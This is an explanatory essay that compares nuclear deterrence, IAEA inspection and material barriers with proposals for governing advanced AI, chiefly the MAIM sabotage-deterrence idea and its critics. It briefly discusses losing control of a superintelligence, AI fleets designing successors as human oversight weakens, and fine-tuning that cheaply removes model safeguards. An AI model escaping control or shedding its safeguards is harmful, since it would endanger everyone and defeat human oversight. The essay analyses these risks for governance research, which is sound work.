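# Deterrence, inspection and barriers to entry: can they control AI development?

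## What are the three strategies, and how did they work for nuclear weapons?

Eighty-one years after the first nuclear weapon exploded, nine countries have them, and no state has used one in war since August 1945. Three strategies helped to limit the spread and use of these weapons. The nuclear powers deterred one another by threatening to retaliate. Nearly all other states agreed to let international inspectors count their nuclear material. Newcomers also faced a barrier to entry (a cost or shortage that keeps them out), because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which exporters learned to guard.

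Researchers, AI companies and governments now ask whether the same strategies could control the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them fear either that a state could gain what strategists call a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough to dominate all other states, or that someone could build a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and lose control of it. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. A month later Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, replied that the two technologies differ too much and that nobody had hard evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The debate has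 since grown into a small field. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on what nuclear history might teach us about AI.

### How AI is made and copied

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. In later stages, the model attempts problems, such as programming tasks, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

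All of this is simple arithmetic in enormous quantity. People in the field use "compute" to mean both this work and the chips that do it, and they measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text, and inference takes about two. To illustrate with round figures, training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion pieces of text takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,500 years, so the developer uses about 35,000 of them in a data centre and finishes in 100 days.

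Running one copy of a trained model is a far smaller job than training it, and a few machines can do it. The weights fit in a file of one or two terabytes, small enough for a portable disk. Whoever has that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating any of the training. A thief could take the file, and some developers publish theirs as an open-weight model, which anyone may download. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that after such a release anyone trying to stop the spread can do very little, and that a little further training, or "fine-tuning", removes a model's safeguards cheaply. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut called distillation. Chips still matter to all these people, because running a million copies at once takes a data centre, but the expensive part, the training, happens only once.

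### Deterrence: the ability to strike back

Strategists distinguish two ways of discouraging an act. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as a good missile shield would, while deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union relied almost entirely on punishment to deter each other. By the later 1960s, each could destroy the other as a functioning society even after absorbing a surprise attack. This condition became known as mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

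The most important words here are "even after absorbing a surprise attack". Suppose two rivals each had 1,000 missiles at known sites, and a surprise attack could destroy all of them. Whichever side fired first would win. In a crisis, each side would therefore have a reason to fire, and knowing that the other had the same reason would push it to fire sooner. Having enormous arsenals would not reduce this pressure, and might increase it.

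Now suppose a tenth of the missiles are in submarines that nobody can find. If an attacker destroys a share *p* of *N* weapons, (1 − *p*)*N* are left to retaliate, which in this case is 100. Afina and Lewis cite calculations that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation. Even if the true figure is higher, a hundred warheads on a hundred cities would cancel any victory, so there is no longer anything to gain by striking first. Just as important, a leader who sees an ambiguous blip on a radar screen loses nothing by waiting to find out what it is.

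Both powers worked to keep things this way. The United States sent its first missile submarine on patrol in 1960. In 1972 the two signed a treaty that capped missile defences, because defences help a country that strikes first. They only have to stop the few enemy missiles that survive its attack.

But MAD deterred the use of nuclear weapons and did little to stop states from building them. Carl Robichaud, who funds nuclear-security work, wrote in *Asterisk* magazine in 2023 that the two sides still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. To stop rivals from getting a bomb, Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Those raids are arguably a closer precedent than MAD for the best-known AI deterrence proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance.

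### Inspection: counting kilograms

The first American plan for controlling nuclear technology, the Baruch Plan of 1946, went much further than inspection and would have given an international body a monopoly of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead and refused. The more modest Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 succeeded. States that had already tested a bomb promised not to pass the technology on, and to negotiate about disarmament, with no deadline. The other members promised not to acquire bombs and to accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping others from getting the bomb. On that reading, inspection grew out of deterrence and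 was not a substitute for it.

The inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, and for each plant and period the inspectors check a sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Measurements are never perfect, so the agency needs a rule for how large a discrepancy matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which one can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent of which is the isotope uranium-235), 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20 per cent, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

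A second set of figures is used to decide how often inspectors should visit, so that they notice a theft before the thief has finished making bomb components. Turning plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal into components takes about 7 to 10 days, assuming everything else is ready. Starting from spent reactor fuel, it takes one to three months, and from low-enriched uranium, three to twelve. Both sets of figures are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, and that if the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, which the agency can hardly afford.

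Cheating is still possible, and the glossary lists methods such as falsifying records, using dummy fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. But these methods are all used inside plants that the inspectors know about, and the system's major failure happened outside those plants.

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but they saw little more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything and gave the IAEA the right to look anywhere. Thorne (1992), a member of the inspection team, describes what followed in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. The inspectors soon located most of the declared fuel, so the old bookkeeping had some value, but everything else was suspicious. At Tarmiya, officially a transformer factory,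 they noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large buried discs just after the first inspection team had left. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project helped to identify the discs as magnets for separating uranium isotopes by a method that the United States had long since dropped. On the next visit, guards held the team up at the gate of a military camp while nearly a hundred heavy vehicles left by the back. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw the convoy, and others chased it by car and photographed it.

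In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium, all previously unreported. By the IAEA's measure, that is close to 40 significant quantities, although Iraq would still have had to enrich it. In September inspectors seized papers in Baghdad that documented work on the weapon itself. In an interview from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one veteran of these inspections called the inspectors' powers "dream conditions for verification". The inspectors had these powers because Iraq had just lost a war, and they also had other governments' spy photographs.

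The IAEA had been checking whether states' declarations were correct, and it concluded that it must also check whether they were complete. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Before that, according to a 2002 IAEA booklet, inspectors routinely saw only agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. Under the protocol, a state must report on its whole nuclear industry and give inspectors access to any place on a nuclear site and to other locations where related work might go on. States join voluntarily. In June 2025, by the IAEA's count, 191 states had inspection agreements and 144 of them also had the protocol. Verification takes time even under the protocol, and for 2024 the IAEA could conclude for only 75 states that *all* their nuclear material was in peaceful use.

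In 2023, Afina and Lewis called the International Atomic Energy Agency's record "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq, and counted Iran as a success so far. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that nobody outside Iran can now account for its high-enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The agency has also never inspected another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Force and inspection can interfere with each other. In Iran, the bombs wrecked the machines that inspectors had been monitoring, and the inspectors lost track of the uranium those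 machines had enriched.

### Barriers: scarce material, or states that chose not to?

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their difference in mass, which is about one per cent. Plants usually pass a uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which enriches it very slightly. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the weapons-grade level of 90 per cent.

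Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and decays twice. Extracting it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel requires chemical processing behind heavy shielding. Producing plutonium, like enriching uranium, takes an industrial plant and years of work, and leaves traces that inspectors can find in tiny amounts. After India tested a device in 1974, the exporting countries raised the barrier further. They agreed on a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and the group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group set guidelines for sensitive exports.

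Scarcity is one explanation for why there are nine nuclear states and not thirty. Robichaud prefers another, that most states could have built a bomb, thought about it, and decided against it. He has good evidence. Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa all built bombs without being rich, and about two dozen countries keep some ability to build one as a hedge. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the means by the 1970s, and other forecasters of the time assumed that any state that could build the bomb would. They were roughly right about how many states would be able to build one, but wrong to assume that those states would do so. Sweden, Canada and Australia all seriously considered the bomb and gave it up. Washington and Moscow protected allies that went without, the threat of sanctions discouraged cheating, and after Hiroshima many leaders came to see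 the weapon as something a decent country did not own.

The two explanations overlap. Even a barrier that a determined state can overcome delays it by years, which gives its neighbours time to notice and to offer protection or threaten sanctions. How much each contributed still matters a good deal for AI. If scarcity was the main reason so few states built the bomb, tight control of chips might do much to control AI. If the main reason was choice, chip controls would only delay states, and somebody would have to give them a reason not to want AI. That looks harder than it was for the bomb. Robichaud himself says that nuclear weapons have little value for the vast majority of NPT members, while AI promises enormous benefits to everyone.

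### What researchers take from the comparison

Hatz sorts her 43 works into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation, which draws on reactor rules and has little to do with bombs. Her main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two are not much alike. The comparison provides terms for thinking about rivalry, such as MAIM. It also provides warnings. Soviet spies infiltrated the wartime bomb project despite its secrecy, and Ord, in one of the reviewed works, infers that an AI project could not keep its key ideas secret for long either. Finally, serious people once proposed an international monopoly on atomic energy, which makes it easier to propose something equally drastic today.

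A favourable verdict was perhaps to be expected from this sample. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without working through a nuclear case, and she notes that some of the strongest criticism has appeared in magazines and newspapers. Still, the reviewed authors openly acknowledge where the analogy fails. Sastry and colleagues, who compare chips with uranium, concede that chips give off no radiation to detect and that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the release of a model's weights. Baker is more hopeful. He argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one, if inspectors concentrate on the chips and the methods are ready in time.

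Klyman and Piliero emphasize civilian use most. They argue that a power station needs neither bomb-grade enrichment nor reprocessing, whereas the same AI model that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The line between civilian and military nuclear work is less clear than they suggest, since the NPT lets members enrich and reprocess for peaceful purposes, and some states have come very close to a bomb without breaking any rules. But nuclear inspectors can at least watch for a specific number of kilograms of material. For AI, the nearest substitute is a compute threshold, an amount of FLOP above which a rule applies, and governments would first have to agree on which AI work is dangerous.

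| | Bomb programme | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, by the tens of thousands for a large training run |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy them like any other file, but needs chips to run them |
| Civilian use | Power stations need no bomb-grade material, though enrichment plants can serve both ends | The same model serves both ends |
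| Visibility | Large plants and radioactive traces, yet Iraq hid its programme for years | Large data centres, but from outside nobody can see what the chips compute |
| Clear moment of violation | Diversion of a significant quantity, or a test explosion | None that states agree on |

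## How would deterrence by sabotage work?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to stop a feared technology before it exists, as Israel's raids on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors were. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They expect states to sabotage a rival's project if it comes close to building a superintelligence, and they expect a state that foresees this to hold back.

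### Earlier plans: a moratorium and a Manhattan Project

The idea of stopping AI development by force is older than MAIM. In March 2023, an open letter asked all AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the safety of superhuman AI since 2001, replied in *Time* that six months was far too little. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough–We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023), called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would cap the compute anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient, and track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips anyway, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even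 at some risk of nuclear war.

Yudkowsky defends the proposal in a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. The force he has in mind resembles law enforcement because only states would use it, everybody would know the rule in advance, and anyone could avoid it by obeying. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, diplomats would first explain how frightened the United States and China were, and conventional weapons would follow only if diplomacy failed. He wants the threat stated bluntly because leaders have started wars after misreading polite warnings, as Hitler may have done in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990. Yudkowsky has conceded that threatening a country that never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, though he counts the 1981 raid on Iraq as a precedent.

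Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium, one that nobody enforces. Armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the pause. And if neither side can check on the other, each will suspect secret work and continue its own. Yudkowsky's version addresses this problem, but it requires the United States and China to agree first and then act together against anyone who defects. MAIM can begin without a treaty because the rivals threaten each other.

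In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a single national project, "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI first (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Hendrycks and colleagues reject this plan too, arguing that China could see such a complex from space and would not wait for the result. The plan works only if rivals would rather accept permanent inferiority, or a risk of extinction, than try to stop it.

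### Why a rival would interfere

If a state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, the state may soon have weapons that nobody else can match. If it loses control, the system may endanger everyone, including the state's own allies. Either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so the rival has reason to act without knowing which to expect. Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, remark that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.

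People disagree about how much a state could do with a superintelligence it controlled. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that such a system could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that stops everything. Either would end the enemy's ability to retaliate, on which nuclear deterrence depends. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a superintelligence could do this, because he thinks the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. The case for MAIM rests on governments thinking that they might lose their nuclear deterrent, whether or not they would. Even a government that sees only a 10 per cent chance of that has a great deal to worry about.

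Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human work, could turn a lead of months into an unbridgeable one. They call this an "intelligence recursion". If automated research ran ten times as fast as ordinary research, to take an invented figure, a state that began three months before its rival would make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. Human oversight would also be weakest during this period, so the risk of losing control would be highest. That is why Hendrycks and Khoja single out automated research as the activity to deter.

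### Why a state that expected sabotage would hold back

MAIM also depends on sabotage being fairly easy. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would spend on research. Even a buried data centre would have employees who might be disloyal and software that might be hacked.

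Whether sabotage would work as a deterrent depends on how developers build AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the institute where Yudkowsky works, Barnett and Scher (2025) agree that rivals can probably see and disrupt projects that need many thousands of advanced chips. But if a little further training could make an existing model dangerous, there might be no large target to watch or hit.

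Now take the point of view of the state that is tempted to race. Let *V* be the value it puts on winning, *C* the cost of the project and *q* the chance that a rival wrecks it. The expected gain is

(1 − *q*)*V* − *C*

and the state should hold back if *q* is greater than 1 − *C*/*V*. If winning is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to be more than 90 per cent likely to succeed before the project stops being worthwhile. That is a demanding standard for deterrence by denial, and a bigger prize makes it more demanding still. Suppose, however, that the rival would also inflict some further damage *D* whenever it wrecked the project. The threshold falls to (*V* − *C*)/(*V* + *D*), which is 45 per cent if the damage is as large as the prize. The numbers are made up, but they suggest why a strategy of sabotage might need some deterrence by punishment behind it.

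The state must also consider what it loses by holding back. In an ordinary race, a state that stops gets overtaken. Under MAIM, the rival's project is equally exposed to sabotage, so stopping does not let the rival win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the intended result as a reciprocal slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM could be useful even against a state that raced anyway. That state would have to divert resources to defending itself, and it might choose less risky methods if its rivals had tied their threats to the riskiest ones. This claim is easier to believe than the much stronger claim that no state would race.

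### The escalation ladder

States could interfere with an AI project in milder or harsher ways, and Hendrycks and colleagues arrange these as an escalation ladder, a term from nuclear strategy for a series of increasingly serious steps:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which sets a project back without revealing who did it, or perhaps that anyone did.
3. Overt cyberattacks, which disrupt the project visibly.
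4. Physical attacks on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower steps have plenty of precedents. Barnett and Scher list Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than their attackers, so these cases are weak evidence of what the United States and China would dare to do to each other. Barnett and Scher themselves say that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation.

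An escalation ladder lets a state try mild measures before harsh ones and gives it a way to communicate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if talks have failed to convey what the state will not tolerate, a limited early attack can convey it instead. An attack that engineers mistake for a software fault may delay the project, but it cannot warn anyone, so covert steps work mainly by making the project fail. Visible steps can also serve as signals.

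The lower steps may not last, either. Barnett and Scher ask whether each method of attack would work only once, because the victim would learn to defend against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI projects might become fully resistant to hackers and saboteurs. Missiles would then be the only threat left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

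MAIM's name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD). MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before the event it fears, because sabotage may come too late once a rival has a working superintelligence. The state therefore does not need forces that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja say the American campaign to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme is a closer analogy than MAD. The victim also does not need to know who the saboteur was, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever carries it out. MAD has had to prevent nuclear war for decades, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

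Acting beforehand has a cost, however. Hidden submarines let a nuclear power wait out a false alarm, but a leader who suspects that a rival has begun automated AI research may not have that luxury. Barnett and Scher state the condition for stability in terms of "breakout time", the time a country needs to get secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

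If states come to doubt that this holds, they have a reason to attack early, perhaps on poor evidence.

### Measures to keep the threat stable

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to manage the situation deliberately, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to missile defences at two sites each, later one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. That was far too few to stop a full-scale attack, so each government in effect agreed to leave most of its own people exposed. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

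For AI, the equivalent is an understanding that nobody will harden its largest data centres against attack. Even a rumour that a state was burying one could make rivals suspect a bid for dominance. The two superpowers could check compliance with the 1972 treaty by satellite, and satellites would probably detect excavation on that scale too, but not better cybersecurity or more careful vetting of staff. A deeper difficulty is that Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips and model weights kept away from terrorists and rogue states. As Barnett and Scher put it, security must be strong enough to keep out such groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to see one another's progress and sabotage it. It is far from clear that any level of security meets both requirements.

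Some other measures are simpler. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another in advance what is on their escalation ladders, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja would add regular talks about red lines, the acts that would trigger a response. They think these lines can start out somewhat vague, which critics dispute. Another proposal is for states to build their largest data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. The lower death toll would presumably also make a strike easier to order.

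Inspection is meant to distinguish a project that could upset the balance of power from a data centre that only answers customers' questions. The two may look the same from outside, and a nervous state might attack the wrong one, so the threat of sabotage gives the owner of a harmless data centre a motive to let inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the most realistic route to verification, because states will not rush to build a verification system without a strong reason. The threat of sabotage would have to supply the kind of pressure that defeat in war put on Iraq to admit inspectors.

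Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches, which would let states stop a dangerous project without attacking it. Barnett and Scher ask for something similar, a "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centres. They would also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling some data centres and chip factories, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required navies to scrap ships. They observe that, with enough monitoring and dismantling, MAIM comes to resemble a negotiated system for halting dangerous AI work. That would be fairly close to what Yudkowsky asked for, although MAIM's supporters would have reached it through threats.

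### Is MAIM a description or a policy?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that "MAIM is the default", meaning that states can already sabotage one another's AI projects and would do so if sufficiently alarmed. They separately claim that governments ought to preserve this situation and make it safer. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that governments should try to escape the situation as fast as possible. If states would not resort to sabotage, there would be no deterrence to preserve, and governments would have to create the threat.

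The distinction affects how one judges the objections. Critics say that MAIM could lead to attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that the stabilising measures reduce it. That reply is fair if the descriptive claim is true. But they also speak of converting a default of "unstructured preemption" into stable deterrence, which suggests that sabotage is possible today but has yet to be made *mutual* and *assured*.

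In support of the descriptive claim, Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI companies, and that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks. This makes it likely that states are getting ready, but it is weaker evidence that a president would order an attack. Barnett and Scher have "considerable uncertainty" about whether a regime of this kind is likely. Leaders also do not talk as though they are being deterred. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues quoted President Trump as proclaiming that whoever wins AI wins. However, MAIM is supposed to deter fully automated AI research. AI coding agents now have a crucial role in building new systems, but no state is publicly known to have fully automated this research, so the threat has not yet been tested.

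Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing the attacks states would carry out, not advocating them. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja went further, writing that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own.

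## Could a state see the danger in time, and would its threat be believed?

To disrupt such a fleet, a government would first have to know that it existed. To deter a rival from starting one, it would also have to make the rival believe the threat. David Abecassis examined both problems a month after Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed MAIM, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. The essay, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), starts from ordinary deterrence theory, especially the work of the political scientist Michael Mazarr, and lists seven conditions for success:

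1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the deterred state could gain.
7. The deterred state responds to costs and benefits.

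His example is the American effort to deter China from invading Taiwan. Washington deliberately leaves open whether it would fight, a policy called strategic ambiguity. The only doubt is about the American response, because everyone knows what an invasion is and China could hardly launch one unseen. Under MAIM, there is also doubt about whether the forbidden act has taken place.

### Automated research has no obvious starting point

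Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI merely assists. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. That would clearly be more than assistance, but a company is unlikely to get there in one step. It would more likely hand over the coding first, then the running of experiments, then some of the decisions about which experiments to run. Abecassis calls this the "salami slicing" problem, because a rival can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

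A little arithmetic shows how awkward this is. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the research work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then runs

1/(1 − *f*)

times as fast as before. That is twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times as fast at 90 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent. Real laboratories would gain less, because they also have to wait for experiments to finish. Still, most of the acceleration comes from the last few slices, and those are the hardest to notice. The company uses the same chips in the same buildings, and some of its staff have less to do.

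By then there may also be little time left. Abecassis objects that a state which waits for automated research to begin has chosen the last possible moment to react, and some people think the process could run too fast for outsiders to identify it at all. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months to years to produce a superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time for sabotage. But at the short end of that range, it would be hard to meet Barnett and Scher's condition that detection and response together take less time than the breakout. If the breakout takes two years, a government can spend six months confirming its suspicions, but if it takes three months, the spies, the analysts and the head of government all have to finish within weeks, without knowing when the breakout began.

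Abecassis sees several difficulties with trying to gain time by forbidding the abilities that make automated research possible. Abilities tend to improve together, so a model trained to program better will probably also be better at AI research, and a ban would cover ordinary commercial products. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, by training it further or giving it better tools, so a model that tests below the limit in March may exceed it by June. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, partly from stolen messages in which the developers themselves are guessing.

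### What a rival could observe

Chips, data centres and their power supplies are the easiest parts of AI development to see from abroad. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that they are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter just as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it surprised them. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and a secret project would presumably be harder to follow.

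There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies working on the most advanced models, several of them spread over many sites, and a few more in Europe. He thinks China has the easier job, because security at Western companies is poor and an authoritarian state can watch its own researchers much more closely. The Chinese habit of releasing models openly does help American agencies somewhat. If he is right, the United States can see less of its rival's work than China can, and so has more reason to fear the worst.

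A state that monitors its rivals poorly can miss a real bid for dominance (a false negative) or see one that isn't there (a false positive). China might stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service, for instance, and Washington might mistake this for a dash towards superintelligence. False positives can outnumber real discoveries even when the spies are good. If 10 of 200 large AI projects are bids for superintelligence, an intelligence agency that flags 90 per cent of the bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects will raise 9 true alarms and 19 false ones. A leader who attacked after every alarm would hit the wrong target about two times out of three.

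Better spying would reduce the errors, but an agent who can find out how close a company is to superintelligence can usually also steal its methods, and the victim cannot know which the agent came for. Arnold adds that a state in the lead would have good reason to spread false information that makes it look less advanced than it is. During the Cold War, the superpowers tolerated some spying because it reassured them. It is unclear whether states would tolerate it when the same secrets could give a rival the lead.

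Inspections would help a state see the danger in time, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish automated research it cannot see, and it needs inspectors in the data centres to see it.

The only solution he finds is for a state to threaten visible targets, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI, until its rival lets inspectors in. He says this seems unprecedented, that states have good reason to resist blackmail, and that information obtained this way would need very careful checking. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on a milder pressure, which comes from an owner's fear that a nervous rival will attack a harmless data centre. This pressure is strong only if such a mistaken attack is likely, but inspection is meant to prevent such attacks.

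### Can a vague red line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce rules containing vague words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that tax law is so fragile because it spells everything out, which lets people go right up to the limit of what is legal. But they accept that a threat can be too vague. Rivals would learn very little from a threat to attack any state that builds "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a term with dozens of definitions.

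This is a persuasive reply to the demand for precision, but it helps less with the problem of monitoring. When a power grid fails, everybody knows at once, and the only uncertainty is whether the damage was bad enough to bring retaliation. A fleet of AI researchers working inside an ordinary data centre gives no such obvious sign. A state can be vague about how it will respond, or about how much visible activity it will tolerate, but its threat won't deter a rival that expects to go undetected.

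Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states could change the line after drawing it. If automated research turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections that states set up to watch for it could help enforce earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. This is plausible once inspectors are in place.

### Does sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Even if a state sees the danger, MAIM depends on how often sabotage works and how long the damage lasts, because it relies mainly on deterrence by denial.

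The subtlest attacks would interfere with training. Developers already find the outcome of a training run hard to predict, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this would help hide sabotage, since a disappointing model might just be bad luck. Abecassis points out that engineers track a model's performance closely during training and keep saved copies, so they can go back to the last good one. If they took ten days to notice an attack, they would lose about ten days of training.

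Attacks that break machines do more lasting damage. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Abecassis says it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected, which agrees with a common estimate of about 1,000 machines out of 9,000. Iran replaced them and went on enriching. If a similar attack destroyed 11 per cent of the chips at the start of a 100-day training run, the rest could finish it in about 112 days. This comparison somewhat understates the damage sabotage could do, because the chips in a training run have to work in step, and a few faulty ones can hold up thousands of others. But engineers can isolate the faulty chips, and Abecassis notes that they can also turn off the power before an attack spreads.

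The record of bombing is more troubling. In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq's French-built research reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had not firmly decided to make one. The raid prompted Saddam Hussein to set up a secret weapons programme. It also forced Iraq to give up on plutonium from that reactor and enrich uranium instead, which was slower and harder. The buried magnets that inspectors found in 1991 came from this effort. By then, by her account, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

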